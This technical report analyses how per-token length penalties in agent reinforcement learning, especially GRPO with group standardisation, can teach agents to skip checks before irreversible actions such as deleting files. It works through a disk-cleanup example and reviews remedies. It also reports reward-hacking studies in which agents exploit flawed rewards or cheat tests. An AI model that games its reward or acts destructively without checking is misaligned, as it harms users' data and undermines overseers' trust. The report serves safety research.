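# Dense token costs versus rare catastrophic penalties in agent reinforcement learning

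## How token costs and harm penalties enter an agent's training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule grades what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Developers of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, use reinforcement learning after an earlier stage of training on text, and increasingly to train agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes, so it can edit files, search the web or change a database. The model writes both its commands and the reasoning that comes before them in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller.

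Generating tokens costs money and takes time, so developers have reason to want fewer. Some commands also do irreversible damage. An agent that checks before it acts will avoid some of this damage, but checking uses tokens. Both concerns can enter training through the reward. A token cost is any part of the reward that falls as the agent uses more tokens; a length penalty is a token cost that developers write into the reward as an explicit formula. A harm penalty is a large negative reward for an attempt that ends in serious damage. Agents may learn to stop checking because the token cost applies all the time, while the harm penalty applies very rarely, perhaps never.

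### From attempts to updates

Suppose an agent has to free space on a disk, and it attempts the task several times from the same starting point. Each complete attempt is an episode (many papers say "rollout"). The episodes differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In one, the agent lists a folder's contents before deleting it. In another, it deletes the folder straight away. From here on, "deliberation" means the tokens the agent uses to check what an action will do before taking it.

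A program then scores each episode. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the correct one, and for a coding task it runs tests. This score is the reward. The same reward may be good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm converts it into an advantage, which measures how far the episode scored above or below a baseline. The algorithm raises the probability of the episode's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change, up to limits that most algorithms place on a single update.

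Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict scores and so supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It has no critic. The other episodes on the same task serve as the baseline:

advantage of an episode = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

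As *OR Else* (2026) puts the sign rule, a positive advantage means that a response scored above its group's mean and a negative one that it scored below. The DeepSeek researchers drew 64 outputs for each question, and in the version with one score at the end they gave every token in an output the same advantage. So the tokens in which the agent listed the folder rise or fall together with the tokens in which it deleted it. (The paper also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, but somebody then has to supply a model that can judge steps.)

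The division at the end of the formula, called group standardisation, puts all groups on a common scale, however widely their rewards vary. It also changes how much each task counts. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weighting. An improvement counts least on tasks that the agent solves half the time, and increasingly more as the success rate nears zero or one. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that tasks with many failures and a few successes then count for less, though they may be instructive. DeepSeek has also dropped the division, and in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

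Standardisation also removes the original scale of the rewards. If a group's episodes differ only in one penalised feature, doubling the penalty on it leaves every advantage unchanged. A very small token cost can therefore produce advantages as large as those from a much larger one, and doubling an already large harm penalty may barely change the update.

When every episode in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Li and Shi (2026) build on this fact in *RLVP*, a paper on agents that place phone calls and resolve support tickets. They observe that with a pass-or-fail reward, learning stops early in training, when every episode on a hard task fails, and again late in training, when every episode succeeds. An additional reward helps only if it varies among episodes with the same outcome. Li and Shi have useful signals in mind, but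 a token cost also meets this condition. Once the reward includes a token cost, shorter episodes score higher than longer ones even in a group where every episode succeeded.

### Why developers charge for tokens

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) gives several sound commercial and technical reasons to charge for tokens. The computation for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory needed to generate text grows in proportion to its length. Even a rich company may lose money if it has to match a competitor's offer with a model that reasons at great length. Shorter reasoning also gives quicker answers and lowers carbon emissions. According to *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), training becomes more expensive as episodes get longer, and long reasoning can become the bottleneck.

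Much of what a token cost removes is waste. In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhu and Li describe "overthinking", long and redundant chains of reasoning on trivial questions, and report that longer reasoning does not consistently improve results. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer short correct answers. It used about half the tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with similar accuracy, and 30% fewer on the harder MATH set, where accuracy fell by one percentage point. The training took only 100 steps, so a token cost works quickly. In mathematics, though, the grader can check whether the shorter reasoning was good enough, at least to reach the right answer.

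In its simplest form the reward is:

reward = task score − (price per token × number of tokens)

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this form, with length measured as a share of the maximum, and recommends a small weight so that the penalty changes the reward only slightly. A small weight keeps the reward for a long correct answer above that for a short wrong one, but the shorter of two correct answers still earns more reward, however small the weight.

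A token cost can enter training through discounting instead of an explicit penalty. Discounting makes a reward worth slightly less the later it arrives. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* and note that it can be interpreted as a small cost per token.

Several developers report training with length penalties. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists one among the rewards for both reasoning and agent tasks. Its use on agent tasks matters here because most published work on the subject concerns mathematics. DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, Speciale, with a reduced length penalty to see what longer thinking could do. Speciale reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it also had extra data and a different reward method for proofs. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company set a different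 length penalty for each of three levels of reasoning effort. Arora and Zanette mention that the report on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a length penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for a model from the software company ServiceNow. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), on a reasoning model trained across scattered computers, penalizes distance from a requested length, so thinking too briefly is penalized too. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) includes a length penalty in the reward for agents that search the web.

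Most laboratories disclose nothing comparable. Pardinas and colleagues complain that developers often keep parts of their training recipes hidden even when they release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Zhu and Li list models with adjustable or hybrid reasoning from Anthropic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Tencent and others, but a product may think briefly on easy questions because of a length penalty, training on short examples, or a switch that the user sets. An outsider who sees a commercial agent skip a check therefore cannot infer from that behaviour that a length penalty caused it.

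### The claim, and the problem of credit

According to the claim under examination, the token cost slightly lowers the score whenever the agent deliberates, and deliberation makes up for this only in the few episodes where it prevents damage. Most updates would therefore favour episodes in which the agent skipped deliberation, and over a long run the agent would learn to skip it.

WideSeek-R1 and Apriel-Reasoner penalize only length beyond a threshold, so the premise that every token adds a penalty does not always hold. Under such a rule, a short check in a short episode incurs no penalty. The claim about dense token costs fits best when every token is penalized, and next best in long agent tasks that run close to the threshold.

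Training also gives the agent no credit for preventing harm, because the data don't record damage that didn't happen. An agent might list a folder, find the only copy of someone's photographs in it, and leave it alone. The disk has space, the task passes, and the grader records a success. In another episode in the same group, the agent deletes a different folder without looking, but nothing of value is lost. That episode also counts as a success and uses fewer tokens. The careful episode therefore gets a lower reward and perhaps a negative advantage, and the algorithm makes its tokens less probable, including those used for the check.

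The check can still receive credit when another episode in the group causes harm. If one episode destroys the photographs and incurs a harm penalty, the group's mean reward drops, and the careful episodes now score above it. So do the episodes in which the agent skipped the check and was lucky, and these score slightly higher because they were shorter. The penalty directly reduces the probability of the harmful episode's tokens, including those that carried out the deletion without checking. This requires a harmful episode in the group. An agent that has learned to check every time produces none, so its checks differ only in length. The token cost then gradually shortens them until some episodes skip the check and accidents return.

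Research on mathematics has met a milder form of the same problem. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports an experiment that cut off two models' reasoning at 90% of its length to test how well the reasoning up to that point supported the answer. In some short, correct episodes, the model had guessed from inconclusive reasoning. Even a perfect grader marks these episodes correct, so training reinforces the guess. The paper hypothesises that this is why methods that save tokens often lose quality. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another side effect. Its controller, a model that decides how long another model reasons, can avoid a penalty for going over budget by giving up early on unsolved questions. The paper's remedy is to penalise wrong answers that leave budget unused.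 This works because the grader can identify wrong answers, but when an agent skips a check and happens to do no harm, there is no wrong answer to penalise.

None of this establishes the claim yet, because the size of a penalty matters as well as its frequency. A rare harm penalty may be large enough to outweigh many small token costs, and we have to calculate whether it does.

### Harm that is rare, harm that never comes up, harm that nobody scores

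People who say that harm is "sparse" in training may mean any of three situations, and the claim has a different force in each.

The agent may do damage in a small share of training episodes, where the grader detects it and the penalty enters the reward. With plain rewards and enough episodes, the average update then accounts for both the token costs and the accidents. The remaining difficulties are size and noise, because most of training pushes the agent toward brevity and an occasional bad episode pushes hard the other way. A developer can reduce these problems by setting the harm penalty in proportion to the token cost, collecting more episodes per update, and choosing an algorithm that does not rescale the penalty until it has little effect.

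Harm may also be possible in the training environment but never occur during the run. The folder with the only copy may exist in just one of a very large number of tasks, or reaching it may take an unusual sequence of commands, and the run ends before any episode gets there. A harm penalty in the reward then has no effect, however large it is. The token cost is the only consideration bearing on the check that affects the updates, so the claim is strongest in this case. For the penalty to have an effect, the developer has to make the dangerous situation occur, either by oversampling it (presenting it more often in training than it arises in use) or by searching for the conditions under which the agent fails.

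Finally, the environment may be unable to produce the harm, or the grader may be unable to detect it. Agents commonly train in disposable copies of a computer that hold nothing of value and are deleted after the episode. Li and Shi contrast these with real phone calls, which nobody can take back or replay. A grader that only runs the tests at the end will pass an episode in which the agent wiped an unrelated folder. Running more episodes does not help. Searching for failures does not help either, because a search needs some way to recognise them. The developer has to build a different environment or grader.

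Li and Shi measured the effect of changing the grader. They trained a small model of 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs on a real command line, and compared an outcome-only reward with one that added a penalty for each destructive command. The agent committed 3.71 violations per episode under the outcome-only reward and 0.66 with the penalty. Task success was about equal and very low, 12% against 10%, so the result provides little evidence about agents that are good at their work. On easier tasks that Li and Shi designed, agents trained with the outcome-only reward solved the task but broke a rule, such as "read a file before changing it", in nearly every episode. Adding the penalty brought violations on these tasks close to zero without reducing success.

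Unlike a harm penalty, Li and Shi's penalty applies to the dangerous command itself, whether or not damage follows. Dangerous commands are far more common than disasters, so this penalty provides a much more frequent training signal. However, someone has to specify in advance which commands are dangerous in which circumstances. When they trained with the penalty but no task reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

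## A worked example: an agent that can check before it deletes files

This example returns to the agent that has to free disk space and can list a folder's contents before deleting it. The check uses 500 tokens, and the developer subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for each token, so a check lowers the reward by 0.05. Freeing the space earns a reward of 1. If the agent skips the check, 1 episode in 1,000 ends in serious damage, which checking always prevents. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculations are original to this example except where a named paper supplies a result.

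For simplicity, we also assume that the agent always frees the space, that the two kinds of episode differ only in those 500 tokens, and that the grader detects every accident and subtracts the harm penalty from the reward. The first of these assumptions matters most when the algorithm uses group standardisation.

### The break-even penalty

An episode with a check always earns 0.95. An episode without one nearly always earns 1, and on average:

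average reward for skipping = 1 − (0.001 × harm penalty)

The two averages are equal when the harm penalty is 50. In general:

break-even harm penalty = token cost of the check ÷ reduction in harm rate from checking

The break-even penalty here is 0.05 ÷ 0.001, or 50. A check that caught only half of the accidents would halve the reduction in accident risk and raise the break-even penalty to 100. A check that also helped with the task would lower it. If checking raised the success rate by five percentage points, that gain would offset the 0.05 without any harm penalty.

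The same formula gives a threshold for the harm rate. With a penalty of 100, checking earns more reward on average wherever skipping causes damage more than once in 2,000 episodes. On safer tasks skipping earns more, so an agent that skips there has correctly learned from the token cost and penalty the developer set, even if those values are wrong. The claim about dense token costs is that training also teaches agents to skip where checking would earn more reward, averaged over all episodes.

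### Why rarity alone creates no bias

If the harm penalty is 100, twice the break-even value, an agent that skips the check saves 50 in token costs over 1,000 episodes but has one accident on average, for a penalty of 100. Its average reward is 0.90 per episode, compared with 0.95 if it checks.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods estimate how the average reward would change if the agent became slightly more likely to behave in a given way, then adjust the agent to increase that average. If the agent checks in a fraction *q* of its episodes, its average reward is 0.90 + 0.05*q*, which rises with *q*, so the expected update favours checking. Most individual updates slightly favour skipping, but the accident that occurs once in 1,000 skipping episodes produces a reward difference 2,000 times as large as the token cost of a check, which more than makes up for its rarity.

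This objection is serious, and the mathematics supports it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses an algorithm whose baseline for each episode is the mean reward of the other episodes in the group. It shows that the algorithm's updates are an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected total reward, which means they are right on average however unevenly the reward arrives. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result for a different kind of rare correction. They study programs that pass a basic test by cheating, where a more resource-intensive test audits only some of the passes and lowers the reward of the cheats it catches. As long as the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the expected update depends only on the probability of an audit multiplied by the size of the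 correction. By the same reasoning, a penalty of 100 in one episode out of 1,000 has the same expected effect as a penalty of 0.1 on every unchecked deletion, and some methods do penalize expected harm in this way.

So a rare harm penalty can still teach the agent to check before it deletes files. But this requires conditions that real training may not meet. The run has to be long enough for accidents to appear at about their true rate, the reward has to be able to fall by 100, the update has to grow in proportion to the reward, and the agent has to keep trying both checking and not checking.

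### Too few accidents

If the agent skips the check in 1,000 episodes, the chance that none of them contains an accident is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. So in more than a third of such samples, skipping looks better than checking by the full 0.05, however large the penalty is.

The estimate improves slowly with more episodes. The token cost of a check is the same every time, so all the noise comes from the accidents. With a penalty of 100, the rewards for skipping have a standard deviation of 100 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.16, while the difference to detect is only 0.05. The standard error of an average over *n* skipping episodes is 3.16 ÷ √*n*, so *n* has to be about 16,000 for 0.05 to equal two standard errors. Counting accidents gives the same answer. Over 16,000 skipping episodes, the token savings equal the penalties from eight accidents, while the expected number of accidents is 16,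 with a standard deviation of about four.

Raising the penalty helps at first:

| Harm penalty | Average gain from checking | Skipping episodes before the gain is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.01 | 144,000 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 7,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 4,400 |

The last column never falls below about 4,000, because a larger penalty increases the noise along with the gain. Only more accidents in the data can lower it further, which is why one would oversample dangerous situations and then correct with importance weights.

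The algorithm updates the agent after every batch, without first requiring a result of two standard errors, and over many small steps the errors partly cancel. The figure of 16,000 is therefore only a rough guide to how many episodes a run needs before chance no longer determines the outcome. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained on programming problems for 40 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, for a total of 10,240 episodes. If the agent skipped the check in half the episodes of a run that long, it would cause about five accidents on average. There would be roughly an 11% chance of two or fewer, in which case the token savings over the whole run would exceed the penalties.

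Large penalties can also destabilize training directly. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tried penalties between 100 and 1,000 on a control task where the system has to end up at a target. At 100, the signal was too weak for the system to learn the task, and at 1,000, the updates varied so much that training became unstable. The best setting was 350. Each comparison used a single random seed and the task did not involve language models, so these numbers do not carry over. Language-model agents probably face the same difficulty, though, since an update 2,000 times the usual size may remove useful behavior along with the habit of skipping checks.

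### A floor under the reward

Developers often keep rewards within a fixed range, partly to avoid such updates. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1. An agent then gets −1 whether it frees the space but destroys somebody's photographs or destroys the whole disk. The largest possible loss is 2, so a check that lowers reward by 0.05 raises the average only if skipping it causes harm in more than 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 of episodes, or 1 in 40. The harm rate in this example is 25 times lower. More episodes would not teach the agent to check, because skipping the check earns more reward on average (0.998 against 0.95).

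Many published rewards have a narrower range. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) scales both its safety reward and its ordinary reward to between 0 and 1, so that neither makes the other irrelevant. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest reward with a length penalty, which gives a correct answer 1 minus a small penalty per token and a wrong answer 0. If the grader scored an accident as a wrong answer under either scheme, the agent could lose at most 1, so a check that reduced the reward by 0.05 would be worthwhile only if skipping it caused harm in more than 1 episode in 20.

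Arora and Zanette also keep their objective between 0 and 1, and they design the token cost so that any correct answer, however long, earns more than any incorrect one. Under a rule of this kind, an accident always scores worse than an episode with a check. But the agent is choosing between a small, certain token cost and a small chance of an accident, so how much worse the accident scores also matters. An agent with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 still earns more on average by skipping the check.

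A developer can avoid the problem by lowering the token penalty. With a maximum loss of 2 and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the 500-token check is worth making if its total token penalty is less than 0.002, or 0.000004 per token. This works for an algorithm that uses rewards at their original scale.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

The original GRPO applies group standardisation, which discards that scale. This changes the result completely, even with a penalty of 100 and unlimited episodes.

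Sixteen episodes is a realistic group size; *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of length penalties in reasoning models, uses 16 attempts per question. If eight episodes check and eight skip, the chance that none of the skipping episodes causes harm is 0.999 to the eighth power, or 99.2%. When none does, each checking episode has a reward of 0.95 and each skipping episode has a reward of 1. The mean is 0.975, and every reward lies 0.025 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.025. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives each checking episode an advantage of −1 and each skipping episode an advantage of +1.

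If tokens were 1,000 times cheaper, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. So cheaper tokens, which would have solved the problem under the reward floor, do nothing here. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which weakens the effect once the token cost is about as small as that constant.)

Other papers describe the same loss of scale. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) states that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2 (*GDPO*, 2026). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) warns that the division magnifies noise when the scores in a group are close together. A token cost has no noise, but it also produces rewards that are close together when every episode succeeds.

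#### The largest advantage an accident can have

In the remaining 0.8% of groups, at least one skipping episode causes harm. The algorithm limits the effect of the 100-point penalty on the update there, because it divides by the standard deviation, which an extreme reward also increases.

Let *d* be the distance of the harmful episode's reward below the group mean. Distances above and below a mean cancel, so the other 15 rewards lie above it by a total of *d*. The sum of their squared distances is smallest when they share this total equally, at *d* ÷ 15 each. The squared distances of all 16 rewards therefore add up to at least

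*d*² + 15 × (*d* ÷ 15)² = (16 ÷ 15) × *d*²

The variance is this sum divided by 16, so it is at least *d*² ÷ 15, and the standard deviation is at least *d* ÷ √15. Dividing *d* by the standard deviation therefore gives at most √15, or about 3.87, so the harmful episode's advantage can't go below −3.87, whether the penalty is 100 or a million. For a group of *K* episodes, the lower limit is −√(*K* − 1).

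Li and colleagues prove the equivalent bound for implementations that divide the sum of squares by 15 instead of 16, where the limit is 3.75. They also calculate how the limit affects a scheme that audits 28% of suspicious answers and enlarges the penalty to make up for those it doesn't audit. If the audit catches one cheat in a group of four cheats and four honest failures, that cheat's advantage is −2.42, very near the limit of −2.47 for a group of eight, while each of the three uncaught cheats gets +0.59. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the update for this group slightly favours cheating. Without the division by the standard deviation, the update would clearly discourage cheating. The enlarged penalty did reduce cheating in their training runs, so the calculation for one group is not enough to predict how a run ends. But about a quarter of the episodes in those runs were cheats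 at the outset, whereas the deletion example has one accident in 1,000.

#### How common harm has to be

With a penalty of 100 and one accident in the group, the harmful episode gets an advantage of −3.87, each checking episode gets +0.257, and each episode that skips the check without causing harm gets +0.259. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if the agent's only decision is whether to check, the total advantage of the checking episodes determines the direction and size of the group's update. This total is −8 without an accident, about +2.1 with one and about +3.0 with two. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it averages −7.9 over all groups, so the expected update strongly favours skipping.

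The average reaches zero when harm occurs in roughly 16% of skipping episodes. At that rate, a quarter of the groups contain no accident and contribute −8 each, while the rest contribute about +2.7 each, so the two nearly cancel. With plain rewards and the same penalty, checking becomes worthwhile at a harm rate of 0.05%, about 300 times lower. Raising the penalty doesn't narrow this gap, because the advantages in groups with an accident are already at their limits. Larger groups lower the threshold somewhat, to about 6% in a group of 64 (the number of outputs per question in *DeepSeekMath*) with half of the episodes checking.

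The update also depends on the mix of behaviours in the group. If 15 episodes check and one skips, the lone skipping episode gets +3.87 when nothing goes wrong and −3.87 when it causes harm. Because these are equal in size, the update favours skipping unless more than half of all skipping episodes end in damage. Always checking is therefore unstable, because the agent's first few skips will almost certainly go well and receive the largest advantage the formula allows. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) derives a similar result for GiGPO, a related method that compares actions taken from the same state. GiGPO tends to give too much credit to an inferior action that appears only once and happens to succeed.

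### When success also varies

This assumes that every episode completes the task. Token cost is then the only part of the reward that varies within a harmless group, so it determines the whole update, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies its effect. If some episodes fail, the failures contribute most of the standard deviation, and token cost affects the update less.

Suppose exactly half of the checking episodes and half of the skipping episodes free the space. The standard deviation of rewards in a harmless group rises from 0.025 to about 0.5. The total advantage of the checking episodes becomes −0.4 instead of −8, so the group favours skipping 20 times less strongly. In practice, one side would have more successes by chance, which typically moves the total by about two in either direction. The effect of the token cost would then emerge only over about a hundred groups. Groups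 with an accident hardly change, because the accident still contributes nearly all of the spread in their rewards.

Even so, the average update would favour checking only if the harm rate reached about 2%, and in the example it is 0.1%. Variation in task success makes the distortion much smaller but doesn't remove it. The distortion is worst when the agent has already mastered the task, because nearly every episode succeeds and task success varies little. Training on routine jobs such as clearing a disk would come closest to this, and those jobs also give an agent the most opportunity to become careless.

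Other simplifications matter less. The original GRPO also divides each episode's update by its length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a separate bias that makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer. In the deletion example, if all checking episodes have one length and all skipping episodes another, this division weakens the updates from groups with and without accidents by the same factor, so the 16% threshold does not change. The example also treats a check as a single yes-or-no decision. A real agent can check briefly, or check only folders whose names look important, and the break-even formula then applies to each kind of folder separately.

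### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes to drop both divisions and calls the result Dr. GRPO. In a harmless group from the example, each checking episode then has an advantage of −0.025. In a group with one accident and a penalty of 100, each has about +6.2. The totals for the eight checking episodes compare as follows:

| | No accident (99.2% of groups) | One accident (almost all of the other 0.8%) | Average over all groups |
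|---|---|---|---|
| With division by the standard deviation | −8 | +2.1 | −7.9 |
| Without it | −0.2 | +49.8 | +0.2 |

The average changes sign, and the objection from expected reward holds again, but the noise also returns. More than 99% of groups still favour skipping, and the average is positive only because of a few very large updates. It takes about 2,000 groups for the average of +0.2 to be two standard errors above zero. With eight skipping episodes per group, that is 16,000 episodes, the same as before.

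Anything else that limits large updates can reverse the sign again. Li and colleagues point out that their result about expected updates does not extend to the actual change in the model's parameters when the training software clips large gradients or rescales them, as common optimisers do. Suppose the software updates the agent after every group and limits the total to 25 in either direction. The rare +49.8 becomes +25, and the average falls to about zero. A lower limit makes it negative. Real batches contain many groups, which softens the effect, but if a developer removes standardisation and leaves strict gradient clipping in place, the clipping may cause the same problem.

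Tests on ordinary tasks give little sign that the division matters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics with four variants of the algorithm, some with the division and some without. Average accuracy ranged only from 50% to 54%. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found little effect in mathematics too, though removing the division improved results where a learned model supplied finely graded scores. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* studied agents that search for information, which are closer to the subject of this report. Keeping or removing the normalisation again made little difference, which the paper leaves unexplained.

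These results do not carry over to rare harm. When the reward is simply right or wrong, only one thing varies within a group, so the division changes how much each group counts but not which answers it favours. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* makes this exact for very large groups. Training increases the success rate itself without the division, and twice the arcsine of its square root with it. The second quantity always rises with the first, so a higher success rate is better under both versions. The reversal in the deletion example needs two things that vary, one in every group and the other in very few, and a separate denominator for each group.

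One remedy this suggests is to keep dividing, but to use a single denominator for the whole batch, as Liu and colleagues do. The ratio between the token cost and the accident penalty within a batch then stays as the developer set it. This helps only if most batches contain an accident. With 512 questions, 16 attempts at each and half of the attempts skipping the check, fewer than 2% of batches would have no accidents. With 16 questions, 88% would have none, and only the token cost would again vary within those batches.

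Liu and colleagues also discard questions on which every attempt gets the same score. If a developer applied this filter to the task score and harm penalty before subtracting the token cost, the filter would remove every group without an accident. The remaining groups would all push the agent towards checking. The agent would have to attempt about 125 groups for each one the algorithm used. The filter would also remove nearly all the pressure to be brief.

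Another remedy is to standardise each part of the reward separately and then add the results. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with the usual order, in which the algorithm adds task reward and safety penalties first and then standardises the sum. Each part's effective weight becomes the weight the developer chose, multiplied by that part's standard deviation and divided by the standard deviation of the total. Changing the weight on one penalty therefore also changes how much everything else counts. In a small simulated grid that an agent has to cross without stepping on lava or running down its battery, standardising the parts first gave more stable learning. *GDPO* recommends the same order for rewards with several parts.

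In the deletion example, standardising the harm and token parts separately gives the developer back some control. In harmless groups, the harm part is constant and contributes nothing, while the token part contributes −8 times its weight. In a group with one accident, the harm part contributes a total of about +2.1 times its weight. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the two parts balance when the weight on harm is about 485 times the weight on tokens. A larger weight makes the average update favour checking, which no penalty could do when the algorithm standardised the total. Equal weights would teach the agent to skip the check, even though they might look like a natural default.

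Removing the division also makes ordinary updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response is right, advantages shrink by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A developer who makes the change may therefore need to adjust the learning rate before comparing the two versions.

### An agent that has stopped checking

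The agent can learn from a group that checking is better only if it checks in some of that group's episodes. At first it checks in half of all episodes, so nearly every group includes episodes with and without a check. When it checks in 1 episode in 100, only 15% of 16-episode groups contain a check. At 1 in 1,000, only 1.6% do, and only about one group in 4,200 contains both a check and an accident.

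The expected update shrinks accordingly, even with plain rewards and no standardisation. If a single number controls the probability *q* of checking, by way of the usual S-shaped function that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, the expected change in that number is proportional to

*q* × (1 − *q*) × 0.05

When *q* falls from one half to 1 in 100, this becomes 25 times smaller, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 250 times smaller. The objection is correct that it still favours checking, but recovery at that pace could take longer than the run. An early stretch of training without accidents can therefore have lasting effects.

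Standardisation makes recovery even harder because it discourages checks most strongly when few remain. In a harmless group with one checking episode and 15 skipping ones, the checking episode has an advantage of −3.87. Using 500 tokens to check reduced its reward by only 0.05, but its advantage is as low as that of an accident with a penalty of 100.

If no episode in the group checks, the agent learns nothing about checking, even when one episode causes harm. The harmful episode gets a large negative advantage, and the other 15 share a positive advantage of the same total size. Because all 16 skipped the check, the changes to the probability of skipping cancel. The agent may still learn something narrower, such as to avoid a command that only the harmful episode used. If no episode causes harm, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data*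 (2026) examines a way to use groups in which every answer is correct, by adding artificial examples with a reward of zero. This makes the rewards differ again, but in the deletion example it would reinforce all 16 skipping episodes alike, because an artificial failure contains no information about what a check would have found.

Experiments have shown agents settling on inferior behaviour in this way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train language models on small simulated worlds designed to test safety. In one, an agent can complete laps of a course or collect points by exploiting a flaw in the visible reward. The agents found the exploit immediately and GRPO reinforced it. They never completed a lap, so no group contained the better behaviour for comparison. The visible reward settled at about 22, while a hidden score for what the designers wanted ended near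 0, against a maximum of about 50. Increasing the model's size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters did not help. The flaw gives a dense reward for the wrong behaviour, which is worse than a small token cost. But a larger harm penalty would meet the same obstacle, because the agent has to try the careful behaviour before any reward can favour it.

The developer can supply the missing behaviour by telling the agent, in some of the attempts at each task, to check before it deletes files. Every group then contains episodes with a check and episodes without one, and an accident in an episode without a check raises the advantage of the episodes with one. If the instruction is absent when people use the agent, the developer still has to make sure that the agent has learned to check without being told.

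## Length penalties that relax on hard problems

The worked example penalizes every token equally. Published length penalties are more selective because a uniform penalty can damage a model's reasoning. Some exempt wrong answers, some ignore length up to a threshold, and some shrink on problems the model often fails. Any of these exceptions might also keep training from removing an agent's check before a deletion, depending on the details of its formula.

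### Penalising only correct answers

Arora and Zanette give a wrong answer a reward of 0, whatever its length. A correct answer earns:

reward = 1 − *α* × S((length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same problem. S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* at 0.1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.95. An answer one standard deviation longer earns 0.927, and an answer one standard deviation shorter earns 0.973. A 10,000-token solution to a hard problem therefore loses the same 0.05 as a 300-token solution to an easy one, if each is of average length for its problem.

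Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, the model that maximises this reward gives the shortest correct answer to every problem, so the length penalty doesn't reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that a given answer to a given problem is always right or always wrong. Deleting files doesn't fit that assumption, because the same commands in reply to the same request can free space on one disk and destroy photographs on another, and the agent can't tell which disk it has until it looks.

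Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) also penalise only correct answers in *Shorten After You're Right*, but add further conditions. They began with the length reward from Kimi k1.5, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer in a group to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers can lose reward but not gain any. When they applied this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, the model's answers collapsed to very short ones and its accuracy became unstable. They explain that penalising long wrong answers discourages exploration, and that a model may need long reasoning to find a method that works.

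Their "lazy" penalty applies only when the answer is correct, when it exceeds the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a set tolerance (200 tokens in the logic runs), and when the accuracy of the whole batch is close to its best so far (within five percentage points in those runs). The length part of the reward is then:

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

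"Shortest" and "longest" refer to correct answers in the group. All correct answers within the tolerance get 0.5, so shortening them further doesn't increase the reward. If batch accuracy falls too far, the length reward is 0 for every answer until accuracy recovers.

### Lowering the penalty when attempts fail

Pardinas and colleagues use the solve rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, as a measure of difficulty. Apriel-Reasoner made eight attempts at each problem, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt. The penalty starts at 14,000 tokens, and for a correct answer it is:

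penalty = solve rate × (length − 14,000) ÷ 2,000

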